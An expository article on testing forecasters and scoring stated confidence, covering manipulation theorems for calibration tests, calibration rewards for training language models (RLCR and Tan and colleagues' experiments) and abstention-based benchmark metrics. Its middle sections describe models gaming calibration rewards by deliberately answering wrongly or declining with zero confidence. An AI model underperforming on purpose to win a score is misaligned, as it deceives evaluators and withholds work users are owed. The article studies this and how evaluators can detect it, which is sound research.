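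As a result, the sum of the squared errors grows by at most 1 a day on average, whatever the weather. Lasting miscalibration would make that sum grow with the square of the number of days, so the average error beyond the width of the bins must shrink. Gupta and Ramdas (2022) prove in *Faster online calibration without randomization* that it shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of forecasts, and that no strategy can guarantee a faster rate in general. Hart proves that some strategy guarantees an expected ordinary ECE of at most 0.1 after 1,000 forecasts.

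*Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) calls this "backcasting", because the procedure predicts nothing and only tends to make today's error offset earlier ones. The strategic forecaster in the previous section also repaired a record, but had to know some later outcomes for certain. Foster and Hart suggest that the ease of the trick may help explain why good calibration is so common among election forecasters and tournament champions, but they do not claim that any of these forecasters use it deliberately.

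### Why a stricter test does not help

A forecast can be calibrated and still miss a simple pattern. If the weather repeats the cycle dry, dry, wet, wet, a constant forecast of 0.5 is calibrated overall, and on odd and even days separately, but it misses that a wet day always follows two dry ones. The tester could add a check for days that follow two dry ones, and more checks for other patterns. However, Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved in 2003 that a single strategy can, in the long run, pass every such check that a computer could carry out.

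Also in 2003, Alvaro Sandroni showed that the problem extends far beyond calibration. Foster and Vohra's survey sets out his argument.

1. The test gives its verdict after a fixed number of days and uses only the forecasts and the outcomes. Anyone who reports the true probabilities passes with a probability of at least, say, 95%, whatever those probabilities are. A test without this property would reject real experts.
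2. Treat testing as a game between the forecaster and an imaginary opponent, Nature, who picks the weather. The forecaster wins by passing and Nature wins if he fails, so the game is zero-sum.
3. Suppose Nature had to reveal its strategy first, including how it randomises. That strategy is just a probability distribution over weather sequences. The forecaster could work out the chance of rain each day and report it, and by step 1 he would pass with a probability of at least 95%.
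4. By the minimax theorem, what a player can guarantee when the opponent's strategy is known, the player can also guarantee when it is not, provided both may randomise. So there is one random strategy that passes with a probability of at least 95% (or as close to it as the forecaster likes) against every sequence of weather.

Von Neumann proved the theorem for finite games in 1928, and Sandroni used a later extension because forecasts can take infinitely many values. Hart points out that step 4 is logically odd. Every child has a mother, but it does not follow that one woman is the mother of all children. The analogous inference is valid here because the forecaster can randomise.

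*Redeeming Falsifiability?* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2023) retells an example from Olszewski and Sandroni that helps explain this. An urn contains balls of up to ten colours, and a forecaster must name a colour that the tester will not draw. An expert who knows the contents names the rarest colour. If all ten are equally common, she still fails one time in ten, so a tester who wants to keep such experts must tolerate a 10% failure rate. But someone who picks one of the ten colours at random also fails exactly one time in ten, whatever the urn contains. The tester must be lenient enough for an expert facing the least predictable urn, and an ignorant person can exploit that leniency with any urn.

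Olszewski and Sandroni later removed the deadline in step 1, letting the tester watch forever and reject at any time based on the forecasts and outcomes so far. An ignorant forecaster can still pass with almost the same probability as an expert. Harsher penalties don't help either. If an expert would accept the risk of the penalty whatever the true process is, an ignorant forecaster would too, even if he judges his prospects by the worst case.

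Shmaya (2008), in *Many inspections are manipulable*, went further and let the tester see the entire infinite record before deciding. The result holds for every Borel test, a class that covers practically any test one could write down. Shmaya also showed that some tests outside this class escape the result, but the proof uses the axiom of choice and doesn't show how to construct one.

### Forecasts for events that never happen

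These theorems assume that the tester sees forecasts only for the weather that occurred. The tester could instead demand a complete theory in advance, with one forecast for Tuesday if Monday is wet, another if Monday is dry, and so on for every possible history. Dekel and Feinberg (2006) and Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, designed tests of such theories that experts pass and that no ignorant forecaster can be sure of passing. Roughly, the test assigns each theory a set of weather sequences that is certain to contain the actual one if the theory is true, but has no chance of containing it under almost any other theory. The forecaster fails if the actual sequence falls outside the set.

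A complete theory of rain over ten days contains 1,023 forecasts, and one for thirty days contains more than a billion. Nobody could write out the thirty-day theory by hand, but the developer of a computer model could provide the program instead.

A more serious problem is that the protection may take arbitrarily long to work. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, prove that an ignorant forecaster can pick any number of days in advance and generate random theories that will very probably survive that long. This holds for every test that passes true experts, including those that use complete theories. So if the length of the record is known in advance, no such test can reliably screen out ignorant forecasters.

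### Tests that fail some real experts

A tester can also drop the requirement that experts pass no matter what the true process is. In one example from the same paper, the tester rejects anyone whose forecasts are too often close to 50%. Other forecasters pass if their forecasts made the actual record at least K times as probable as forecasting 50% every time would have.

Suppose K = 100, so a forecaster passes if her forecasts make the record at least 100 times as probable as coin flipping does. If she says 0.9 or 0.1 each day and the outcome she thought likelier happens on 18 days out of 20, the ratio is 1.8¹⁸ × 0.2², or about 1,600, and she passes easily. If the weather really is a coin flip, a forecast of r multiplies the ratio by 2r when it rains and by 2(1 − r) when it does not. These average to 1 for any r, so the expected ratio stays at 1, and the probability that the ratio ends at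 100 or more is at most 1%. No strategy can therefore be sure of passing. However, an expert who honestly says 0.5 for events that really are coin flips will fail.

Stewart (2009), in *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, replaces the coin with the tester's own forecasts. The tester starts with prior beliefs about the process and updates them as outcomes arrive, which gives a forecast for each day. To pass, an expert's forecasts must eventually give the observed outcomes a higher probability than the tester's do. Her forecasts must also keep differing from the tester's, by enough that the squared differences add up to infinity. Without this second condition, an ignorant forecaster could say 0.6 on the first day when the tester says 0.5 and, if it rained, pass by copying the tester from then on and keeping her lead of 1.2 to 1.

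An ignorant forecaster fails this test with probability 1 under the tester's prior beliefs, even if he knows those beliefs. A true expert fails only when the tester quickly learns the true probabilities without help, and so hardly needs an expert. The test therefore seems worthwhile for anyone with sensible prior beliefs, but its protection against ignorant forecasters depends on how accurate those beliefs are, and the proof assumes an infinite record.

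Whitmeyer and Zhang use payments instead of a verdict, and assume that a real expert can pay to learn more. Suppose there are two possible outcomes, and the expert receives 250 for ruling one out but pays 600 if it happens. Someone who guesses at random loses 50 on average. An expert who starts out undecided can pay 50 for evidence that is right three times in four, which cuts the expected penalty from 300 to 150 and leaves an average profit of 50. The scheme can screen out ignorant people because it no longer has to attract experts who have nothing useful to say. But to set the amounts, the tester needs some idea of what it costs an expert to learn.

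### Comparing several forecasters

The single-forecaster results change when a second forecaster answers the same questions. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) proposes a test called cross-calibration, which groups days by the combination of forecasts. If one forecaster says 40% and the other says 30% on the same days, the frequency of rain on those days cannot match both.

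In the 100-day example, the base-rate forecaster says 0.5 every day and looks perfectly calibrated when judged on his record alone, but not when his forecasts are compared with the informed forecaster's. It rains on about 90% of the days when she says 0.9 and about 10% of the days when she says 0.1, so his forecast is off by about 0.4 in both groups.

Feinberg and Stewart prove that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities always passes in the long run, whatever the others do. An ignorant forecaster tested alongside her fails unless the true process belongs to a topologically small set. The rational numbers are a small part of the number line in this sense, but a small set need not be improbable. To pass, he would have to stay close to her forecasts from some day onwards. The forecasters must submit at the same time so that he can't copy hers.

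Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) use a simpler test, in which the forecaster who gave the actual record the higher probability wins. This is the same as comparing total log scores. The coin-flip arithmetic applies again, with the true expert in place of the coin, so an ignorant rival has at most a 1% chance of giving the record 100 times the probability she gave it. Unlike cross-calibration, their test has a fixed bound on the number of forecasts it needs, beyond which a rival whose forecasts are far from the truth is unlikely to win.

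Comparing forecasters by log score produces a winner even if none of them knows anything. Olszewski and Sandroni proved in 2009 that several ignorant forecasters can each pass any comparative test that always recognises a true expert, even without coordinating. Feinberg and Stewart's stricter version of cross-calibration prevents two ignorant forecasters from both passing, except on a topologically small set of outcome sequences, but it fails some true experts. It also assumes that the forecasters do not collude, because a group that coordinates its random choices can act as one forecaster.

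*On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) makes a good case for comparing experts rather than testing one alone, since a tester who rejects the only available expert has nobody left to consult. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026) similarly summarises the literature as showing that a tester can identify the better informed of two experts, but can tell a single expert from an impostor only with weaker requirements or extra assumptions.

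### What carries over to real records

The theorems apply to a strategist who knows the test, or at least the odds that the tester will choose each of several tests. Olszewski and Sandroni show that no single strategy can pass every reasonable test. Keeping some of the tests secret until the forecasts are in therefore protects against gaming, as long as forecasters cannot guess which tests are likely.

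The general strategy may also be impossible to compute in practice. Fortnow and Vohra (2009) devised a fast test that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by factoring large numbers, which much of cryptography assumes to be infeasible. Calibration is still easy to game, because Foster's procedure needs only simple arithmetic.

Foster's procedure needs feedback on earlier outcomes. Suppose all the forecasts are due before any outcome is known, and it will either rain every day or never. The forecaster's ECE is one minus his average forecast if it rains every day, and equal to his average forecast if it never rains. These add up to 1, so one is at least 0.5, and he can't guarantee calibration. Collecting all the forecasts in one batch therefore blocks both this procedure and the repairs in the previous section, although anyone who knows the base rate can still pass by forecasting it every time.

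Real records are also short. At 100 forecasts, Hart's bound guarantees only that the strategist's expected error is at most about 0.25, which is a weak guarantee. But short records are noisy for experts too, so the tester has to set a loose pass mark, and Sandroni's theorem applies to tests of any length.

The most important limit is that the theorems concern passing a test, not beating a rival on a proper score. If each day in the 100-day example is equally likely to be of either kind, a forecaster who cannot tell the two kinds apart expects a Brier score of at least 0.25, however he balances his past errors, while the informed forecaster expects 0.09. Backcasting makes his forecasts calibrated but not informative. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) shows that even a real expert who wants to influence the person he advises can pass a calibration test while holding back information.

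A fixed pass mark on the Brier score would not certify a forecaster, because the tester would have to know in advance how predictable the events are. A score of 0.25 is the best anyone can expect on coin flips but is poor for more predictable events. Foster and Vohra conclude in their survey that proper scores are good for comparing two forecasters but cannot validate one alone.

A designer should therefore have several forecasters answer the same questions by the same deadline, without seeing each other's answers, and compare them on a proper score. If there is only one forecaster, the designer can use a benchmark, such as the base rate, a simple statistical model or the designer's own forecasts, and fix it before the outcomes are known. The designer should then publish how far the forecaster beat that benchmark on those questions.

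## Scoring confidence in answers the model chooses itself

The guarantee behind proper scores fails when the party being measured also chooses the answer it reports its confidence in, as a language model does. If the model answers "banana" to every question in a history exam and reports zero confidence each time, it is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0, the best possible.

The Brier score is proper, but this only means that honest confidence is best for a given answer, not that the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If an answer has a chance c of being right, a model that honestly states c expects a penalty of c(1 − c). A weather forecaster can't influence this term, but a model can by choosing its answer. The penalty is largest at c = 0.5 and falls to zero when the answer is sure to be right or sure to be wrong. On a difficult question, a model that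 can't guarantee a right answer can almost always give one it knows is wrong, state zero confidence and avoid the penalty. The log score has the same weakness, since its expected penalty is also zero at both ends.

### Paying for right answers

The obvious repair is to reward correctness as well. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and the model then loses k times its Brier score. At confidence c, a right answer earns 1 − k(1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −kc². An honest model therefore expects

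c[1 − k(1 − c)²] + (1 − c)(−kc²) = c − kc(1 − c).

A deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence scores 0, so an honest attempt has a higher expected score only if this expression is positive. If the model has a 0.3 chance of getting a question right, c(1 − c) = 0.21. The expected score of an honest attempt with k = 2 is then 0.3 − 0.42 = −0.12, so the model does better by failing on purpose. Lowering k to 1 raises the expected score to 0.3 − 0.21 = 0.09, which makes trying the better choice.

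The expression equals c(1 − k + kc), which is negative whenever c is below 1 − 1/k. With k = 2, the model gets a higher expected reward by deliberately failing any question it has less than a one-half chance of answering correctly. With k = 1, the expected reward is c², so deliberate failure never helps. Values of k below 1 are also safe, and they give the model a stronger incentive to answer correctly. But they weaken the incentive to state confidence accurately, because misstating it by d lowers the expected reward by only kd².

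### Three conditions for a safe reward

Tan and colleagues worked out which rewards are safe in general, including ones where the bonus for a right answer depends on the stated confidence. They require three things:

1. A right answer earns more the higher the stated confidence, and a wrong answer earns less.
2. Whatever the model's chance of being right, stating that chance has a higher expected reward than stating anything else.
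3. The expected reward of an honest model rises with its chance of being right.

Of the conditions, a calibration score on its own violates the third. When that condition fails, some lower chance of success earns a better score than some higher one. A model can always lower its chance of success by answering some questions with gibberish, so it has an incentive to do so.

They show that the first condition follows from the second, and the third is easy to check. If the model's chance of being right rises by one percentage point, then one time in a hundred it collects the reward for a right answer instead of the reward for a wrong one. (It will also adjust its stated confidence slightly, but small changes near the honest value make almost no difference to the expected reward.) So the expected reward rises as long as a right answer earns more than a wrong one at the same stated confidence.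 By the first condition, the gap between the two is smallest at the lowest confidence, so the designer only has to check that a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one there. For the Brier reward, a right answer at zero confidence earns 1 − k and a wrong one earns 0, which gives k ≤ 1 again.

### Why the log score needs a floor

If the designer replaces the Brier score with the log score, no bonus for correctness is large enough to make a right answer always score higher than a wrong one given with the same confidence. As the stated confidence approaches zero, the log score of a right answer falls towards minus infinity, while that of a wrong answer approaches zero.

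The table shows the expected reward for an honest attempt under three reward functions. A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0 under all three.

| Chance of being right | Brier, k = 1 | Brier, k = 2 | Log score plus 1 for a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

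With a bonus of 1, the log score makes failing on purpose worthwhile on any question where the model's chance is below about 65%.

Setting a minimum stated confidence solves the problem. With a minimum of 1%, the log score of a right answer is at least ln 0.01, or −4.61, and that of a wrong answer is at most −0.01. A bonus of 4.6 for right answers then ensures that they score at least as high as wrong ones. Lower minimums need larger bonuses. In the experiments of Tan and colleagues, the lowest possible confidence was 1/202, or about 0.5%, which requires a bonus of about 5.3.

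In *REHEARSE*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues had language models play a game of 50 multiple-choice questions with four options each, scored with a version of the log score, and then read the record of the game before answering new questions. Confidence could not go below 1/4, the success rate of random guessing, and at that confidence right and wrong answers both scored 0. This rule keeps a model from gaining by picking an option it knows to be false. Without it, a deliberate error at zero confidence would earn 0.42 points, twice what an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right can expect. *REHEARSE* says that strict properness ensures the score "cannot be gamed", but properness alone would not prevent this strategy.

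### From a 1966 paper to RLCR

Tan and colleagues trace scores that reward correctness and honest confidence together to a 1966 paper by Emir Shuford, Arthur Albert and Edward Massengill in the journal *Psychometrika*. In the paper's setting, restated for language models, the respondent offers several possible answers with a confidence for each, and earns a fixed extra reward if the right answer is among them. The 1966 paper also describes a truncated log score, an early form of the floor.

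In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Mehul Damani and colleagues at MIT applied the idea to language models that reason before they answer. Their method is called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1. The reward is the one derived above with k = 1. They proved that a model maximises this reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating that probability as its confidence. They also proved that any bounded proper score can replace the Brier score if the bonus is large enough.

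They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA, a question set that requires combining facts from several passages. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other sets, covering mathematics, science and general knowledge.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on other sets | ECE on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
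| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Correctness, then a separate model for confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Brier score only | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Brier score only, answers left alone | 62.0% | 0.08 | 52.8% | 0.25 |

RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point and removed nearly all of the calibration error. On unfamiliar questions, the calibration error was still large, at 0.21. Asking the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence only reduced its HotpotQA error from 0.37 to 0.34.

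The last two rows show further training of the model that had already learned to answer correctly. In the first, the researchers used the Brier score as the only reward, and the model stopped answering correctly and gave empty or trivial answers with confidence 0. In the second, they used the same reward to train only how the model wrote its analysis and confidence. The model stayed accurate because the reward no longer affected its answers. This is a second way to prevent this gaming, and it suits designers who want to leave a model's answers unchanged.

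The MIT team also tried the log score with a bonus for right answers. In an artificial guessing game, the model saw up to five draws from five options with unknown odds and had to predict the next one. The instructions allowed it to answer −1 with confidence 0 if it was really unsure. Under the log reward it did so nearly every time and got nothing right, while under the Brier reward it predicted 34.4% of draws correctly. But the log reward didn't cause this problem on HotpotQA, where the model got 59.5% right. So when the paper came out in 2025, it was unclear whether too small a bonus for correctness would cause trouble on ordinary questions.

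### Exploitation on ordinary questions

Tan and colleagues showed in 2026 that it can. They trained three small models: Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, Qwen 3 with 4 billion, and Gemma 4 E2B, the smallest version of Google's open model. They trained Qwen 2.5 on four sets of questions (HotpotQA, a modified version of it, and two mathematics sets, BigMath and DeepMath-103K). Because they lacked computing power, they trained Qwen 3 on only two of these sets and Gemma on one.

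When the Brier or log score was the only reward, every model ended with an overall accuracy of 1% or less on every set. Qwen 2.5 had a calibration error of about 0.005, the lowest confidence it could state.

The most informative results come from the modified HotpotQA. Each question normally comes with ten passages, two of them relevant. The researchers removed two passages at random. A question counts as easy if both relevant passages remain, medium if one is missing, and hard if both are missing, in which case the model has to rely on memory. The table shows how Qwen 2.5 did after training with different rewards.

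| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard | All | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 42.0% | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Brier, k = 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 41.7% | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Brier, k = 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 28.6% | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Log, bonus 1 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 9.5% | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Log, bonus 5.3 | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 41.9% | 0.10 | 0.23 |

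Only the two rewards that fail the third condition reduced accuracy much. Training with k = 2 produced 16% fewer right answers on easy questions than training for correctness only, 45% fewer on medium ones and 54% fewer on hard ones. The theory predicts this pattern, since failing deliberately increases the model's expected reward only where its chance of success is low.

The two exploited rewards also produced the best calibration errors and Brier scores in the table. They did best on a third common measure too, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. This was 0.75 for k = 1, 0.89 for k = 2 and 0.97 for the log score with a bonus of 1. A model can easily recognise the answers it got wrong on purpose. Accuracy minus the Brier score, which is the average reward under k = 1, ranks the three rewards correctly, at 0.21,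 0.17 and 0.05.

Towards the end of training, Qwen 2.5 sometimes answered "Unknown" with confidence 0. For Qwen 3, the researchers used another language model to count the answers that declined the question. On hard questions, Qwen 3 declined 53% of the time after training with k = 2, and 6% after training for correctness only. When the relevant passages are missing, "Unknown" may be the answer a user wants. But a designer who wants a model to abstain below 50% confidence should set that threshold explicitly, whereas here it was a side effect of the weight on calibration.

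Even a safe reward can give a model little incentive to attempt hard questions. After training with k = 1, Qwen 3 still declined 25% of the hard questions, about as many as before training. Its accuracy on the full hard set was 18.9%, against 21.3% for the version trained only on correctness. A likely reason is that an attempt with a 10% chance of success is worth only 0.01 under k = 1, but 0.10 when only correctness counts.

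Several results fit the theory less well. On DeepMath-103K, k = 2 cut Qwen 2.5's accuracy from 42% to almost zero, but on BigMath it lowered accuracy by less than one point. The average chance of success may matter, since 42% is below the break-even point of 50% and the BigMath average of 67% is above it. But that doesn't explain why accuracy also held up on the hardest third of BigMath, where the correctness-only model got 32% right. Gemma's results are also puzzling, because it lost about ten points of accuracy under k = 2 but none under the log score with a bonus of 1, which should be easier to exploit. Qwen 3 made so many formatting errors on DeepMath-103K that its results there are hard to interpret.

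Tan and colleagues leave it to future work to determine exactly when models exploit such rewards. Their models were tiny by current standards and ran without extended reasoning, though some of them support it. *Beyond Binary Rewards* suggests that larger models are more likely to make deliberate errors, but neither team trained a model with more than 8 billion parameters.

### Rewards that favour over- or underconfidence

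Rewards that meet all three conditions can still differ in how much they penalize overconfidence and underconfidence. The Brier score penalizes errors of the same size equally in both directions. If the model's chance of being right is 0.7, stating either 0.9 or 0.5 instead lowers its expected reward by 0.04 with k = 1.

One alternative gives a model that states confidence c a reward of c if its answer is right and c + ln(1 − c) if it is wrong. Tan and colleagues call this the Brier-log hybrid, and it penalizes overstatement more than understatement. If the model has a 0.7 chance of being right, stating 0.9 lowers its expected reward by 0.13, while stating 0.5 lowers it by 0.05. They also built a family of rewards that penalize understatement more. In the most extreme version they tested, the penalty is 0.004 for overstating by 0.2 and 0.006 for understating by 0.2. Both penalties are so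 small that the reward is close to rewarding correctness alone.

The tilt would not change the confidence a perfectly rational model reports. Honest confidence is best under all these rewards, and a model that is unsure of its chance of being right should still state its best estimate. The tilt matters because training is imperfect and stops before the model reaches the optimum, so errors in the direction that is penalized less are more likely to remain.

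The experiments mostly bear this out. The table shows by how many percentage points the average confidence of Qwen 2.5 exceeded its accuracy.

| Reward | BigMath | HotpotQA | Modified HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32 | 33 | 55 |
| Extreme tilt towards overconfidence | 18 | 33 | 23 |
| Brier, k = 1 | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 1 | 11 | 5 |

The model was badly overconfident before this training, and a reward for correctness alone does nothing to correct that. With the hybrid, the model was still overconfident on these sets, but slightly less so than with the Brier reward.

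A designer might choose the hybrid where false confidence is dangerous, but it can reduce accuracy. On DeepMath-103K, Qwen 2.5 got 26% right after training with the hybrid and 42% after training for correctness only, although the hybrid gives it no reason to fail on purpose. The cause may again be the weak incentive to try. An honest attempt with a 0.3 chance of success has an expected reward of 0.05 under the hybrid, 0.09 under the Brier reward with k = 1, and 0.30 when only correctness counts.

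### What to report alongside calibration

An evaluator who sees only measures of confidence will prefer the models that fail on purpose. Overall accuracy can reveal the problem, but only if the evaluator compares the model with a version trained for correctness alone. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen 2.5 answered 28% of the modified HotpotQA questions correctly. After training with k = 2, it answered 29% correctly, and its calibration error had fallen from 0.53 to 0.04. A developer who compared only these two results would report slightly better accuracy and far better calibration, and would miss that the version trained for correctness alone answered 42% correctly.

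The evaluator should therefore report accuracy at each level of difficulty, next to the same figures for a model trained the same way but rewarded only for correctness. An outside evaluator usually can't train that second model and will have to ask the developer for it. The breakdown is necessary because models give up selectively, and gains on easy questions can hide losses on hard ones. With k = 2, Qwen 2.5 scored nine points higher than its earlier version on easy questions but lower on medium and hard ones.

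The difficulty labels must not depend on the answers of the model under test. If they did, questions it failed on purpose would end up in the hard group, and its failures would look natural. One independent criterion is whether passages are missing. For BigMath, Tan and colleagues used the success rate of a different model, Llama 3.1 8B.

A drop in accuracy does not prove that a model has exploited its reward. In one variant of RLCR, the MIT team first trained the model on 500 examples of how to analyse uncertainty, then applied the usual reward to mathematics problems. On other subjects, this variant had the lowest accuracy of the versions compared, 43.8%, and the best calibration error, 0.18. When the researchers read the answers, they found that the model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an apparently random number in the answer field, which seems to have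 been a result of the mathematics training. Adding a line to the instructions telling it not to put arbitrary numbers there raised accuracy to 49.8%. Deliberate failure could produce the same pattern of scores, so an evaluator who finds a suspicious drop should read a sample of the wrong answers and the reasoning behind them before calling them deliberate.

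## Scoring the choice to say "I don't know"

Instead of asking a model for a numerical confidence, a test designer can let it either answer or say "I don't know". Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or an abstention. If the model's best answer has a chance p of being right, answering earns p points on average, so guessing is never worse than abstaining.

OpenAI's blog post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model that doesn't know someone's birthday. If it guesses a random date, it has a 1-in-365 chance of scoring a point, so over thousands of such questions it will outscore a model that answers "I don't know". The post also compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with one right answer each. The last two columns of the table show what the models would score per 100 questions with a penalty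 of 1 or 3 points for each wrong answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 | −56 |

o4-mini's accuracy is two percentage points higher, but it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. Deducting just 0.05 points per wrong answer would reverse the ranking.

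Most benchmarks still grade by accuracy. In their 2025 preprint *Why language models hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade responses from 1 to 10, and its rubric suggests that admitting ignorance may score lower than a fair answer containing some falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues therefore doubt that special tests for hallucination (confident false statements) can do much good while the main benchmarks reward guessing.

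### The break-even rule

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. Answering then earns p − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive only if

p > L/(1 + L).

If a correct answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses L points, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above the threshold t = L/(1 + L). A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 3 sets it at 75%, and a penalty of 9 sets it at 90%. The penalty needed for a given threshold is L = t/(1 − t).

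This conversion is easy to get wrong. The preprint pairs a threshold of 75% with a penalty of 2, but its formula gives a penalty of 3. A penalty of 2 implies a threshold of 67%, so a prompt that stated a 75% threshold and a penalty of 2 would contradict itself.

The same rule has a second version, in which a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and an abstention earns t. Answering earns p on average, so the threshold is the same. Multiplying a score from the first version by 1 − t and adding t converts it to the second. The second version avoids negative scores, but readers have to remember that a model can earn t without answering anything.

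On multiple-choice questions, the threshold for answering should be higher than the success rate of blind guessing. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) removed the right option from each question and tested whether models would abstain. The prompt offered 4 points for a right answer and deducted 0.5, 1 or 2 for a wrong one, which puts the thresholds at about 11%, 20% and 33%. A model that sees four options and assumes one is right would expect a blind guess to succeed 25% of the time. It should therefore guess at the two lower penalties, so a guess would not show that it had ignored the penalty.

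### Open rubrics

Some exams, including India's engineering entrance exam and older versions of the American SAT, have long penalised wrong answers. Candidates know the penalty and can work out when a guess is worthwhile. Kalai and colleagues propose the same for language models. Under an open rubric, each question comes with the scores for a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention.

Kalai and colleagues' main argument for stating the penalty for errors is that no model can score best under every possible unstated penalty, unless it is always right. Raising the penalty shifts the advantage from bold models to cautious ones, so developers will disagree about which penalty is fair. If the prompt states the penalty, the best policy is always to answer when the chance of being right exceeds the threshold set by that penalty. The paper calls this behavioural calibration. An evaluator can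 check for it by comparing right and wrong answers across thresholds, without asking the model for a numerical confidence.

They also want the main benchmarks, not only specialised tests, to adopt open rubrics. There has been some movement towards letting models decline to answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, now runs a multiple-choice version of Humanity's Last Exam with an option to decline, for one of its composite indexes.

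In their 2026 paper in *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues tried open rubrics on four leading models, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. One test used a consistency check, a common way to reduce hallucinations in which a model abstains when its answers to the same question disagree. The check cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have dropped it, but it raised the model's score under open rubrics.

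If the check removes ten right answers from a fixed set of 100, it must also remove more than ten wrong ones to be worthwhile at a penalty of 1. At a penalty of 9, removing two wrong answers is enough.

The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But all four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, which correspond to thresholds of 75% and 90%, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. At threshold t, a model that is right on a fraction a of the questions it answers scores an average of (a − t)/(1 − t) per answer, which is negative whenever a is below t. So each model was right on fewer than 75% of the questions it answered at the first threshold and fewer than 90% at the second.

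Kalai and colleagues raise an objection to their own proposal, which is that real users seldom state the stakes. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug dose doesn't add that a wrong answer loses nine points. A model could follow every rubric in a test and still give a confident answer when it is unsure if a question comes without one. The designer should therefore also ask some questions with no rubric and grade them with a penalty that suits the intended use.

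### Abstaining too much

Penalties for wrong answers create the opposite incentive. A model that knows nothing can score zero by answering "I don't know" to every question, which beats all four of those models at a penalty of 3.

Some measures reward abstention much more. *AA-Omniscience*, which Artificial Analysis (2025) launched in November 2025, tests factual knowledge in business, law, health, software and other fields, mostly with questions the company keeps private. It reports three figures:

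- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that are not correct, which includes wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions.
- The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It runs from −100 to 100 and ignores abstentions.

Consider two models that each face 100 questions.

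| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledgeable model | 60 | 20 | 20 | 20/40 = 50% | 40 |
| Silent model | 2 | 1 | 97 | 1/98 = 1% | 1 |

The silent model has a much lower hallucination rate, even though a third of its answers are wrong, compared with a quarter of the knowledgeable model's. This can happen in practice. In the September 2026 standings of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, MiniCPM5-1B, with about one billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%, and a net score of 43, so it must have answered about 24% of the questions wrong, which makes its hallucination rate roughly 73%.

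The hallucination rate can also rise when a model learns more. Suppose the knowledgeable model learns the answers to ten of the questions it used to decline. It now has 70 right, 20 wrong and 10 abstentions. It makes no more errors than before, but its hallucination rate has risen from 50% to 67%, because the rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, and that group has shrunk from 40 to 30. Answering instead of abstaining can therefore never improve the rate, even if the model is certain of its answer.

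The rate also counts toward a more prominent ranking, the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes the index as a weighted average of nine tests, in which accuracy on *AA-Omniscience* counts for 10% and one minus the hallucination rate for 5%. A model that declines every *AA-Omniscience* question therefore still gets 5 points out of 100. The two weights also imply a threshold for answering, which depends on the rest of the model's record. One more answer raises the index of the knowledgeable model above only if its chance of being right is over about 77%, compared with about 34% for the model that declines every question. Using the net score instead would set the threshold at 50% for every model.

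In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the test with version 1.1, which drops questions that had become too easy and adds new ones. The table shows the two best models on each measure in the *AA-Omniscience v1.1* standings. These standings predate Claude Fable 5.2.

| Measure | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1, 68% | Claude Opus 5.5, 66% |
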